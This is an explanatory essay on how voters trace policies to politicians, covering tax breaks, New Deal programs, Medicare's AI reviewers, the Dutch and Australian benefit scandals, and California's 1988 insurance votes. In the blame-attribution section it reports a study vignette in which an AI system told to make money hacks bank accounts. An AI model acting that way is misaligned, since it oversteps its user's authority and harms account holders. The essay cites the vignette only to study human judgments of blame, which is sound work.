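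President Obama's own part was much easier to see. He had campaigned on the tax cut and reminded Congress of it in his State of the Union address shortly before the February poll. *Credit Claiming and Accountability*, a 2025 working paper on how legislators publicize their work, argues that without such publicity most people can't trace policies to their own representatives. Obama's experience suggests that publicity has little effect if people don't believe they have received anything.

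Errors in distributing the credit were easier to notice than its benefits. Employers applied the new withholding rates to nearly everyone, so a person with two jobs could receive the credit twice, and many pensioners received it without qualifying. These people had to repay the money through a smaller refund or a tax bill. The Treasury's tax inspector estimated that this could affect 15.4 million taxpayers.

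Obama at least wanted people to know about the tax cut. A government that took $44 a month from people in the same way would have good reason to keep quiet about it, although its opponents would have equally good reason to tell voters.

### The submerged state

The political scientist Suzanne Mettler uses the term "submerged state" for policies delivered through tax breaks and private firms, which people use without seeing government's role. Examples include Making Work Pay, the tax deduction for mortgage interest, and subsidies for job-based health insurance. Around 2010, American tax breaks for families and individuals cost 7.4 percent of national income, more than Social Security, the public pension program.

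Mettler and Koch (2012), in *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, analyzed a 2008 survey that first asked people whether they had ever used a government social program, and 57 percent said they had not. The interviewers then asked about 21 federal programs by name, and about 95 percent of those who had said no turned out to have used at least one. The share of users who had said no varied widely by program.

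| Program | How people receive it | Users who said they had never used a government social program |
|---|---|---|
| Education savings accounts | Tax break | 64% |
| Mortgage interest deduction | Tax break | 60% |
| Social Security retirement and survivors' benefits | Government check | 45% |
| Medicare (health insurance, mainly for people over 65) | Government or private insurance | 41% |
| Subsidized housing | Reduced rent, after an application | 27% |
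| Food Stamps | Government benefit, with repeated checks on eligibility | 25% |

Some of these people may have known that the government was helping them but disliked the phrase "government social program", which many Americans associate with welfare. Even among people who had used the same number of programs, extreme conservatives had a 31 percent chance of saying yes, compared with 54 percent for extreme liberals. The wording therefore probably made people seem less aware than they were.

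Differences in income are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Users of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a tax credit for low-paid workers, were among the most likely to say they had not used a social program, although the credit serves poorer people, as Food Stamps do. Mettler and Koch think the difference depends on how much people have to deal with government to get the benefit. Their statistical model supports this, but it assumes that income affects people's answers only through the programs they use. That is doubtful, because richer people may be less willing to say they have used a social program.

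A little information can change what people think of submerged policies. In an online experiment that Mettler describes in *Revealing the Submerged State*, she and Matt Guardino asked people whether they supported the mortgage interest deduction, then distracted them with questions about sports and entertainment. Next they explained how the deduction worked and said that most of the benefit in 2005 had gone to households earning at least $100,000. When they asked again, support had fallen among people with low and moderate incomes. Across the policies in the study, people who had started with no opinion also became more likely to express one.

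These people learned both that the deduction existed and who gained from it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two facts. They also gave their second answer soon after reading the information, and it is much less certain that they would remember it on election day.

### Do visible programs win votes?

Hamel tested Arnold's idea on two job programs that President Franklin Roosevelt's government created during the Great Depression. The Works Progress Administration (WPA) hired unemployed people and paid them with checks from the US Treasury. The Public Works Administration (PWA) paid private construction firms, which hired their own workers. Both programs built roads and schools. Democrats in Congress backed them, and most Republicans opposed them.

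Hamel compared presidential election results from 1916 to 1944 in counties that received different amounts of money, adjusting for factors such as unemployment and the share of people living in cities. A county near the top of the range for WPA spending ($89 per resident) moved about 1.5 percentage points further toward the Democrats than a county near the bottom ($10). PWA spending had no detectable effect. Local economies did no better where the WPA spent more, so voters were probably not just rewarding Democrats for general prosperity.

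The programs also differed in other ways. WPA workers came mostly from the relief rolls and were mostly unskilled, so they may have been more grateful for a job than the PWA's skilled builders. Hamel therefore looked separately at school construction in California, where the two workforces were more alike. The WPA again seemed to win more votes, but with only 58 counties, the difference between the programs could have been due to chance. The study also has no records of how individual workers voted. It is still good evidence for Arnold's theory, because the theory predicts the null result for the PWA.

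A 2023 study by Rendleman and Yoder, which Hamel cites, points the other way. It found that governors gained votes after introducing state versions of the Earned Income Tax Credit, especially where the credit was generous. Because families usually receive such a credit in one sum after filing their taxes, they may notice the money even if they think of it as a tax refund. A large benefit may also get enough attention to make up for a confusing design.

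Voters can also get the last step wrong by crediting the wrong party for a policy. Expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poorer Americans, seems to have increased support for Democrats even in states where Republicans were wholly responsible for the expansion, according to a study by Shepherd that Hamel cites.

### Who sees the submerged state clearly

In her 2011 book *The Submerged State*, Mettler argues that industries that profit from these policies see them much more clearly than the public does. For decades, private banks made student loans that the federal government subsidized and guaranteed. A student could reasonably think the bank was simply lending her money, but the bank knew its profit depended on the subsidy and had a strong reason to lobby for it.

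This unequal awareness adds to the advantage that concentrated interests already have over the public. Explaining the policy to voters could therefore give politicians some support against the industry, in addition to improving voters' answers in surveys.

### Medicare's AI reviewers

In January 2026, Medicare started a pilot program, WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays technology companies to review certain treatments with the help of AI before Medicare agrees to cover them. CMS hopes the program will reduce fraud and wasteful care, and plans to run it through 2031.

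The companies receive a percentage of the money they save Medicare, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). CMS says it will monitor denials and cut a company's payments if it finds deficiencies. Each company uses its own proprietary algorithm. CMS and one vendor, Humata, would not disclose how Humata's algorithm works or what financial incentives they had negotiated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*. Licensed clinicians make the final decision on any denial, and patients can appeal.

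In April 2026 the University of Washington's hospitals reported that approvals were taking 15 to 20 days, up from one day for urgent cases and three for routine ones before WISeR. Almost 100 of their patients were waiting for spinal injections to relieve pain, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office. These figures come from a single hospital system, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicted only a modest impact in the first year, partly because relatively few patients use the treatments involved.

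The table applies Arnold's chain to these delays and to a second, hypothetical harm, in which clinicians gradually stop questioning the software. There is no public evidence that this second harm has happened.

| Link in the chain | Patients wait longer for treatment | Clinicians stop questioning the software |
|---|---|---|
| People perceive an effect | Holds: a patient in pain knows that she is waiting | Breaks: the decision looks the same whether or not anyone thought about it |
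| They see the government action behind it | Weak: she may blame her doctor's office or a private company | Breaks: CMS hired the companies, but nobody outside can see how reviewers use the software |
| They see a politician's contribution | Weak: CMS started the pilot without a vote in Congress | Breaks: no politician chose this outcome, and it may develop under several governments |

Journalists and campaigners can help patients trace delays in care to WISeR. The program began in January 2026 and covers only six states, so they can compare waiting times before and after that date, and with other states. EFF, a digital rights group, sued for records of the program and published about 1,000 pages, which it says show widespread delays and denials and reports of patient harm. Senate Democrats have also invoked congressional review of WISeR, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization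 Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*. If that leads to a recorded vote, patients can find out whether their senators support the program.

None of this would show whether clinicians still exercise judgment. CMS could require companies to publish how often clinicians overrule the software and how long they spend on each case, and could have independent doctors recheck a sample of decisions. Without such figures, the companies would know far more than voters about how much humans still decide, and they would have a financial reason to defend the arrangement.

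## Automated benefit decisions in the Netherlands and Australia: whom did voters blame?

Dutch and Australian voters have had several chances to judge governments whose software helped accuse innocent people of owing money, a chance voters have not yet had with Medicare's AI reviewers. The Dutch and Australian scandals were national news for years, and anyone who followed them could name some of the ministers in charge.

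The software was much simpler than today's AI. The Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to decide which benefit claims to check, and the Australian welfare department's software mostly divided people's annual income evenly across fortnights.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays parents an allowance toward the cost of childcare. Between 2005 and 2019, the tax authority, which runs the allowance, wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and told them to repay the whole allowance. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. In DW's *Dutch elections*, a single mother with a net income of €1,900 a month describes how officials ordered her to repay €92,000 within two years, about a third of it interest. They took €900 a month from her bank account, then tracked her down on the highway and seized her car.

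From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score each new claim for risk. It had trained the model on past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand, without knowing why those claims had scored high. For some years, the model's inputs included whether the parent was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection authority ruled discriminatory in 2020.

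A high score led only to a check, and officials decided what happened next. They required parents who could not prove a small part of their costs to repay the whole allowance, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. They also treated all the customers of some childcare agencies as suspects, and singled out about 11,000 families with dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). The model made some of this worse, but much of the injustice would have happened without it.

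The affair attracted wide public attention only in September 2018, thirteen years after the first false accusations. The Dutch had elected four parliaments in that time. Each family got its own letter and could not easily find out about the others. The national ombudsman criticized the treatment of a group of parents in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, spent years getting documents from the government. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, tax officials, judges and parliament itself.

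Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 and stayed on as caretaker until the election that March. The table shows how the parties most involved have done since then.

| Party | Part in the affair | Seats in 2017 (of 150) | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VVD (center-right) | Rutte's party | 33 | 34 | 24 | 22 |
| D66 (liberal) | In the cabinet that resigned | 19 | 24 | 9 | 26 |
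| Christian Democrats | In the cabinet; Omtzigt's party until 2021 | 19 | 15 | 5 | 18 |
| Christian Union | In the cabinet | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Socialist Party | In opposition; Leijten's party | 14 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| New Social Contract | Omtzigt founded it in 2023 | – | – | 20 | 0 |

In the election two months after the government resigned, the four governing parties gained a total of two seats, and Rutte's party remained the largest. The two parties whose members had exposed the affair lost a total of nine seats.

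Voters did reward Omtzigt himself. Dutch voters choose a candidate from a party's list, and about 342,000 chose him, enough for almost five seats. But those votes also counted for the Christian Democrats, whose leader, Wopke Hoekstra, oversaw the tax authority as finance minister. Voting Labour was not a clear way to punish those responsible either. The Labour leader, Lodewijk Asscher, had been social affairs minister in Rutte's previous cabinet, and he resigned over the affair a day before the government did.

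Shortly after the election, a press photographer photographed a note from the coalition talks that suggested a "position elsewhere" for Omtzigt. Rutte denied having discussed him. The denial turned out to be false, but Rutte survived a no-confidence vote. The same four parties formed another government in January 2022.

The affair had its largest effect on an election in 2023, when Omtzigt's new party, New Social Contract, campaigned for more honest and careful government and won 20 seats. Rutte's party lost ten, but he had stepped down as leader and immigration dominated the campaign. New Social Contract then joined a quarrelsome coalition. Omtzigt left politics in April 2025, and his party lost all its seats in the October election. D66, which had resigned from government over the affair in 2021, came first, and its leader, Rob Jetten, became prime minister in 2026.

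New Social Contract's brief success brought into government someone who had warned about the unlawful treatment of parents. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo in 2017 saying that the authority was breaking the law, and her superiors ignored it. She entered parliament for the party in 2023 and a year later became the government member responsible for compensating the victims.

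### Robodebt and the averaged paycheck

Australians on welfare had to report their earnings every two weeks because each payment depended on their earnings in that fortnight. In 2015 the government began comparing these reports with annual figures from the tax office, divided evenly across the year. The press later named the scheme Robodebt.

Suppose, with simplified rules, that unemployed people receive $550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar they earn above $100. A woman works from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, earning $2,000 a fortnight and claiming no benefits. In January she loses her job, and for the next 13 fortnights she correctly reports no earnings and receives the full $550.

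She earned $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have been entitled to only $100 a fortnight. The system calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850, when she owes nothing.

Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on welfare don't. It works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as an expert witness for the later royal commission explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

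Automation made the error far more common. The department's older system flagged about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. From 2016, the new system could send 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Some families said that relatives had killed themselves after receiving a notice.

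The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. That month the government conceded in the Federal Court that debts based on averaging were unlawful. In 2021 a judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" and approved a settlement worth about $1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and canceled debts.

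In May 2019, while the scheme was still running, Australians re-elected the Liberal–National Coalition that had created it. By the May 2022 election, the government had admitted that the debts were unlawful. Labor, then in opposition, promised a royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of inquiry, and won the election.

Election studies mostly attribute the Coalition's 2022 defeat to causes other than Robodebt. ANU Reporter's *6 factors that shaped the 2022 federal election*, which draws on the Australian Election Study's survey of 2,508 voters, lists dislike of Prime Minister Scott Morrison first. The ANU Centre for Social Research and Methods' *Research note* found that, among people who had voted for the Coalition in 2019, those who prioritised climate change were more likely to leave it, while those who prioritised terrorism, immigration or trade were more likely to stay. Robodebt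 could still have lost the government some votes by adding to Morrison's unpopularity, because he had been the social services minister when it began, but surveys without questions about the scheme can't show whether it did.

Voters in 2022 also lacked a full account of who had done what. Commissioner Catherine Holmes published her report in July 2023, calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The new prime minister, Albanese, repeated those words that day in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that he had relied on his department's advice. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that Renée Leon, who had run the department responsible for the scheme from 2017, had broken public service rules 13 times, including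 by misrepresenting legal advice. Investigators with legal powers needed years to divide the blame between ministers and officials, so voters could hardly have done it by election day.

### Clarity of responsibility

Political scientists theorize that whether such confusion protects a government depends on clarity of responsibility, which is how plainly institutions show which party or official is to blame for an outcome. *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (Powell and Whitten 1993) used this idea to explain why bad economies seemed to hurt governments in some countries but not in others.

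A study of 102 elections in 19 industrialized democracies found that the economy had a substantial effect on the governing parties' vote where responsibility was clear, and little effect where it was unclear. Responsibility counted as unclear where, for example, several parties governed together, the government lacked a majority, the opposition controlled the second chamber, or members of the governing parties often voted against one another. In those countries, any party in government could plausibly blame someone else.

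Later tests gave mixed results. *Is Clarity of Responsibility Important for Economic Voting?* (Royed, Borrelli and Leyden, 2000) used other measures and more recent elections, and found little support for the theory. *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote* (Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck, 2017) objects that most researchers split their data into smaller samples and analyze each separately. An effect can then be statistically significant in one small sample but not in another just by chance.

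The most useful revision for these scandals comes from *Clarity of responsibility* (Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci, 2013), which used surveys from 27 European countries to separate the formal rules that divide power from the cohesion of the government itself. For both the economy and public services, voters held governments to account more when they could identify a cohesive incumbent, and the formal rules made no direct difference.

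At first sight, the theory fits both scandals. The government lost the election in Australia, where responsibility was clear, and survived in the Netherlands, where it was blurred. One long-standing alliance ran the Australian scheme from beginning to end, and Morrison, the minister who introduced it, later became prime minister. In the Netherlands, cabinets of different parties had come and gone since 2005. Rutte's cabinet was also far from cohesive, since D66 was still part of it when Jetten told parliament that Rutte's "fingerprints are everywhere".

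But the 2019 Australian election doesn't fit this explanation. Voters re-elected the government even though the same alliance was just as clearly responsible then and the press had been attacking the scheme for more than two years. Responsibility in the Netherlands was also clearer than it looks, since Rutte had led every cabinet since 2010.

Salience, meaning how much an issue weighs in a person's vote, explains all three elections better. A seat in the Dutch parliament took about 70,000 votes in 2021, so the 26,000 parents, some of whom couldn't vote because they weren't Dutch citizens, could not together have filled half a seat. Robodebt had more victims, roughly 2,700 in each Australian electoral district, which is enough to swing a close race. But they would have had to change their votes because of Robodebt, and those who already opposed the government could not. In both countries,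 a large swing required other voters to care about what had happened to the victims.

The pandemic made that less likely in the Netherlands. Trust in the government had risen strongly since the pandemic began, according to the Electoral Bulletins of the European Union. In February 2021, *Will Dutch Voters Keep Right or Turn Left?* (Rodenburg and Otjes, 2021) described public outrage over the affair, yet right-wing parties led the polls. About half of the people who voted for Rutte's party said Covid-19 was very important to their choice, according to the University of Oslo's *The covid-19 vote*. In the same piece, the political scientist Cas Mudde argues that Rutte benefited from his emphasis on leadership. Only 33 percent of voters thought the cabinet had been right to resign, according to Statista's *Child benefits scandal Netherlands*, though some of the others may have considered the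 resignation an empty gesture.

Party loyalty probably helped both governments too. In survey experiments by Tilley and Hobolt (2011), it affected whom people held responsible more than how well they thought things had gone. A loyal supporter of Rutte's party could therefore be appalled by the affair but blame the tax authority rather than the government.

Three elections can't rule out that clarity mattered as well. If it did, it could only have helped once voters cared about the harm.

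### When a developer, a contractor, an agency and a minister share a decision

Modern AI increases the number of people and organizations that could be blamed. Suppose a family wrongly loses its benefits. A minister approved the use of AI for these decisions, an agency adopted it, a contractor built the software, and a large AI company developed the model inside it. Each could say that another should have caught the mistake.

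*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) tested the common worry that officials will escape blame by saying that the computer decided. The 2,483 respondents in the Netherlands held public organizations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. But they held an organization less responsible when an outside developer had built the algorithm than when the organization had built its own.

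American respondents were similarly unwilling to excuse officials for relying on software. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes experiments in which people read about a judge who released a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In one experiment, they blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm had recommended the release than when the judge had decided alone, but a second found no significant difference. Some thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had abdicated a duty. The extra blame did not affect whether they would vote for the judge, so even a blamed official may have little to fear from an election.

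Other studies find that algorithms reduce blame. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed the authorities less for errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. In eight studies of hiring, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* finds that people were less likely to hold a company responsible when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated, because they didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced. The Dutch may be stricter because they remember the childcare affair. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, suggest that the scandal had a similar effect on Dutch officials. In one of their experiments, conducted after the scandal, officials showed no tendency to follow an algorithm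 selectively, and the paper attributes this to greater awareness of discrimination.

Hiring a contractor may protect a minister from blame more reliably than using AI does. *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (2025), with 3,600 participants, found that people blamed politicians less for a failed public service when a private company ran it. The effects were generally weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea than in the Western sample. An earlier experiment in England had found no such reduction in blame.

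Voters may blame an agency even less once they hear about the company that developed its AI model, if they judge the agency as participants in one study judged an AI system's user. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) described a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the system as a much stronger cause of the losses than the user. When the story also included a developer who had skipped security tests, they rated the user as less of a cause, while their ratings of the system barely changed.

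Some of the blame may even fall on the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm, and 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Two participants had each first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company that deployed the system, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved the AI's 15 points to the company, while the other raised the victim's share to 25 percent and cut the company's to 30.

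In 73 percent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame shifted to the victim or the user. Often participants had just increased everyone's share proportionally, but in 27 percent of cases the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase. Welfare claimants could be especially vulnerable to this because many people are quick to suspect them of filling in a form wrongly.

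The minister in the invented case would therefore probably receive little blame, more because a contractor and a developer were involved than because AI was. The evidence comes from people who read short stories describing exactly who did what. Real voters might put all the blame on the agency until they found out that the contractor and the developer existed.

Like the two scandals, all these experiments also begin with an injury. A gradual loss of control might leave no wrongful debts to take to court and no injured families for a politician like Omtzigt to champion. A law could require one minister to approve each AI system by name and report every year on whether staff can still overrule it. Hobolt and colleagues' results suggest that such a rule would do little by itself. Political rivals and reporters would have to point to the minister's signature to make voters care.

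## California's 1988 insurance votes: can simple cues replace knowledge?

A minister's signature on an AI system would be a cue, a simple fact that a voter uses in place of detailed knowledge. Voters often learn who backs a measure and vote on that basis without reading it. If cues work well, voters may not need to understand AI to hold governments to account for it, and rational ignorance would do much less damage than Downs's calculation suggests. The best-known evidence that cues can work comes from a confusing vote on car insurance in California.

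### Five rival propositions

California's car insurance rates rose by an average of 40 percent in three years during the 1980s. Insurers and injury lawyers gave state lawmakers at least $9.2 million over two election cycles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurance Back in Legislature's Lap*. The legislature passed no substantial reform, since any serious law would have cost one side or the other money. In November 1988, voters were given five competing propositions to decide on instead. The vote shares are from Ballotpedia's *California 1988 ballot propositions*.

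| Proposition | Main backer | What it would do | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | Give good drivers a discount and protect lawyers' fees from limits | 41% |
| 101 | Harry Miller, a dissident insurer | Cut part of the premium and limit injury claims | 13% |
| 103 | Ralph Nader and other consumer advocates | Cut rates by 20 percent and regulate them | 51% |
| 104 | Insurance industry | Have insurers pay for injuries whoever caused the accident, and restrict lawsuits | 25% |
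| 106 | Insurance industry | Limit lawyers' share of accident settlements | 47% |

All sides together spent more than $81 million, over three-quarters of it on the insurers' side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. The insurers spent much of their money on advertisements claiming that Propositions 100 and 103 would raise most people's rates. The campaign for Proposition 103 spent $2.9 million, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Insurance Reform in California*, an account by the proposition's supporters.

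The choice was even harder than the table shows. When Californians pass two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails, and the insurers had put clauses into Proposition 104 that conflicted with each reform in Proposition 103. A voter who thought both sounded good and voted yes on each could have helped cancel the rate cut. The campaigns' names did not help voters either. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that a committee called "Consumers for Lower Auto Insurance Rates" received about $1.9 million from Miller's companies and about $133,000 from small donors.

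### Knowing only what the insurers wanted

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed Los Angeles voters leaving the polls to find out how they had coped with the five propositions. He asked which proposition would introduce each of four policies, such as no-fault insurance or a ban on redlining (charging more in certain neighborhoods), and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each proposition. He then compared voters who knew both the details and the industry's position with those who knew only the industry's position and those who knew neither.

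The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group's vote was from that of people who knew both. Lupia left out people who knew only the details, but a later reanalysis of his data added them.

| Proposition | Knew only the industry's position | Knew only the details | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 101 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 103 | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 |
| 104 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
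| 106 | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

People who knew little except what the insurers wanted voted almost exactly like the best-informed group. On Proposition 103, support among people who knew neither the insurers' position nor much about the measure differed from the best-informed group's by 49 percentage points.

The match is probably less close than it looks, because Lupia's test of knowledge was generous. Someone who left an answer blank could earn points for not choosing the wrong propositions, and more than half of people who guessed one answer per question would have counted as well informed. A stricter score, which counts only the answers people gave and subtracts a point for each wrong one, widens the gap for people who knew only the industry's position to between 3 and 8 points. People who knew neither fact are still 11 to 36 points away, so the main finding still holds.

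A harder problem is that Lupia did not choose who knew the industry's position. People who disliked insurers may have been more likely both to notice what the insurers wanted and to vote against it. That could also explain why people who knew the details but not the industry's position voted so differently from the best-informed group. The survey can't separate the effect of disliking insurers from the effect of the cue.

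### When a cue can be trusted

Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins later worked out when a voter should believe an adviser. Lupia's *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) sets out their basic model, in which the adviser may know which of two options is better for the voter and is free to lie. A knowledgeable adviser tells the truth if he wants what the voter wants and lies if he wants the opposite. The voter should therefore believe him only if she thinks he might know which option is better and probably wants what she wants.

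Outside checks can make up for a lack of trust. Suppose the adviser certainly knows the answer, the chance that he shares the voter's interest is c, and there is a chance v that a fact-checker replaces his claim with the truth. The voter then hears the right answer with probability

v + (1 − v) × c

If c is 0.3 and nobody checks, his advice is right 30 percent of the time. If the fact-checker catches 60 percent of claims, it is right 72 percent of the time. Penalties for lying have a similar effect because they deter some lies. Lupia and McCubbins tested these ideas with players who heard advice from someone who might profit from their mistakes, then earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly.

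Few drivers trusted the insurance industry, but its position was still informative for three reasons. Drivers knew that insurers wanted higher profits, the propositions would clearly affect those profits, and the industry was spending heavily. For example, a $30 million campaign that reduces a measure's chance of passing by 20 percentage points is worth the money only if the industry would lose more than $150 million from the measure passing. An industry that secretly wanted the measure would be spending money against its own interests.

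Voters would have learned much less from the insurers' words alone. If voters did the opposite of whatever insurers recommended, the insurers could recommend the opposite of what they wanted. They could also conceal their involvement by speaking through a committee with a friendly name, which costs almost nothing.

Drivers had a second cue in Nader, a famous consumer advocate. An October poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored* found that 70 percent of voters and 60 percent of Republicans viewed him favorably. Lupia (1991) had already shown, in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, that without such credible cues even rational voters can choose the option that is worst for them.

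### How cues fail

In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Bartels found that informed and uninformed people with similar interests voted differently, which suggests that cues don't generally make up for ignorance. He used surveys from six presidential elections to estimate how people would have voted if they had been as well informed as the most knowledgeable voters with similar backgrounds. The average person's chance of voting for a given candidate differed from this estimate by about 10 percentage points. Many of these differences canceled out, but incumbents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost 2 points better.

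In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels later described actual votes as about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips. His method assumes that differences between otherwise similar people come from information, but an interest in politics might also change their views. Even so, an incumbent advantage of nearly 5 points is bad for accountability, because it is larger than the margin in many presidential elections.

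Cues may also be least useful to voters who know little about politics, who need them most. Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, ran mock presidential campaigns and recorded which information participants looked at before they voted. They counted a vote as correct if it matched what the person would have chosen with full information. Relying on shortcuts such as party labels, endorsements and polls generally made politically sophisticated people more likely to vote correctly and novices less likely. For example, an endorsement can mislead a voter who is wrong about why the group backed the candidate.

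Another test came in 2008, when Californians voted on Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins surveyed 1,002 people leaving polling places in San Diego. They first asked whether people wanted much more renewable power even if it raised electricity bills, and later asked how they had voted. They found that 26.4 percent had voted against their stated preference. As in 1988, people who knew that the utilities opposed the measure matched their votes to their preferences about as often as people who knew basic facts about it, but neither group did better than people who knew neither.

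Some of these apparent mistakes may have been sensible. Of the voters who supported renewable energy, 35.7 percent voted no, and some of them may have thought the measure was badly written. The utilities' opposition was a poor guide to the measure's quality, because a utility might oppose a good renewable energy law as well as a bad one. Knowing who would lose money from a proposal is most useful when the voter gains roughly what the other side loses, as with insurance rates.

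Party is the most common cue, and it can reverse accountability by leading voters to judge a policy by the party that supports it. In experiments that Geoffrey Cohen described in *Party Over Policy* (2003), liberal students favored even a strict welfare plan if they read that Democrats supported it, and conservative students favored a generous one if they read that Republicans did. Polls by the Washington Post and ABC News found that 22 percent of Republicans supported missile strikes on Syria in 2013, when Barack Obama proposed them, and 86 percent in 2017, after Donald Trump had ordered some. Support among Democrats hardly changed, going from 38 to 37 percent. The situations differed, but not enough to explain why support shifted only among Republicans.

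In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz found the same habit in election surveys. People usually picked a politician first and adopted his policies afterwards, although their judgments of his performance did affect their votes. Voters who take their view of AI policy from their party can't use that view to judge it.

### Why insurers organize more easily than drivers

Insurers could provide such an expensive cue because they were few and had a lot to lose. The economist Mancur Olson explained this advantage of small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Lower rates benefit every driver, including those who did nothing to win them, so each driver has a reason to leave the work to others.

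Suppose a rate cut would save each of 15 million drivers $100 a year, or $1.5 billion in total, and a $3 million campaign would raise the cut's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The campaign is worth $150 million to drivers as a group, fifty times what it costs. But if every dollar helps equally, a driver who gives $10 raises her own expected savings by a three-hundredth of a cent. An insurer with 15 percent of the market would lose $225 million a year from the rate cut. If money spent against the cut is as effective as money spent for it, each $10 the insurer gives protects an expected $75 of its revenue.

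The insurers behaved much as Olson would expect. By late July 1988, State Farm and Farmers had each given almost $1.5 million to the industry's campaign and Allstate $1.1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurers Give Heavily to Initiative Campaign; $17.6 Million Gathered*. The drivers' campaign relied on mailings that brought in donations averaging less than $10. By Olson's reasoning, those donors should have kept their money, so anger or a sense of fairness must have mattered to them. Still, somebody had to organize them, and the campaign ended deeply in debt.

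The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the outcome also depends on who bears a policy's costs. He sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs are concentrated on a few people or spread over many. The AI examples below are additions to his scheme.

| Wilson's term | Benefits | Costs | Earlier example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | Concentrated | Diffuse | Insurers' exemption from antitrust law | A tax break for a data center |
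| Interest-group politics | Concentrated | Concentrated | Limits on lawyers' fees, which insurers wanted | Making AI companies pay publishers for training data |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Diffuse | Concentrated | Proposition 103 | Compulsory outside audits of AI companies |
| Majoritarian politics | Diffuse | Diffuse | Social Security pensions | Taxes that pay for officials who can work without AI |

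Entrepreneurial politics is named for people like Nader, who organize a scattered public against a group that stands to lose. They usually need a scandal or a crisis, and a 40 percent rise in insurance rates served as one. Client politics doesn't require such a person, because the few who benefit will organize themselves, and the larger public may never notice its losses.

### Winning when few people are watching

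The insurers had been far more successful before the public got involved. They had an antitrust exemption that most businesses lacked, and the law barred the Federal Trade Commission from starting its own study of the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer Backlash*. In 1987 the insurers and trial lawyers agreed on minor changes to California's insurance laws and promised not to sponsor ballot measures against each other for five years. The legislature approved the deal on the last night of its session, with little debate.

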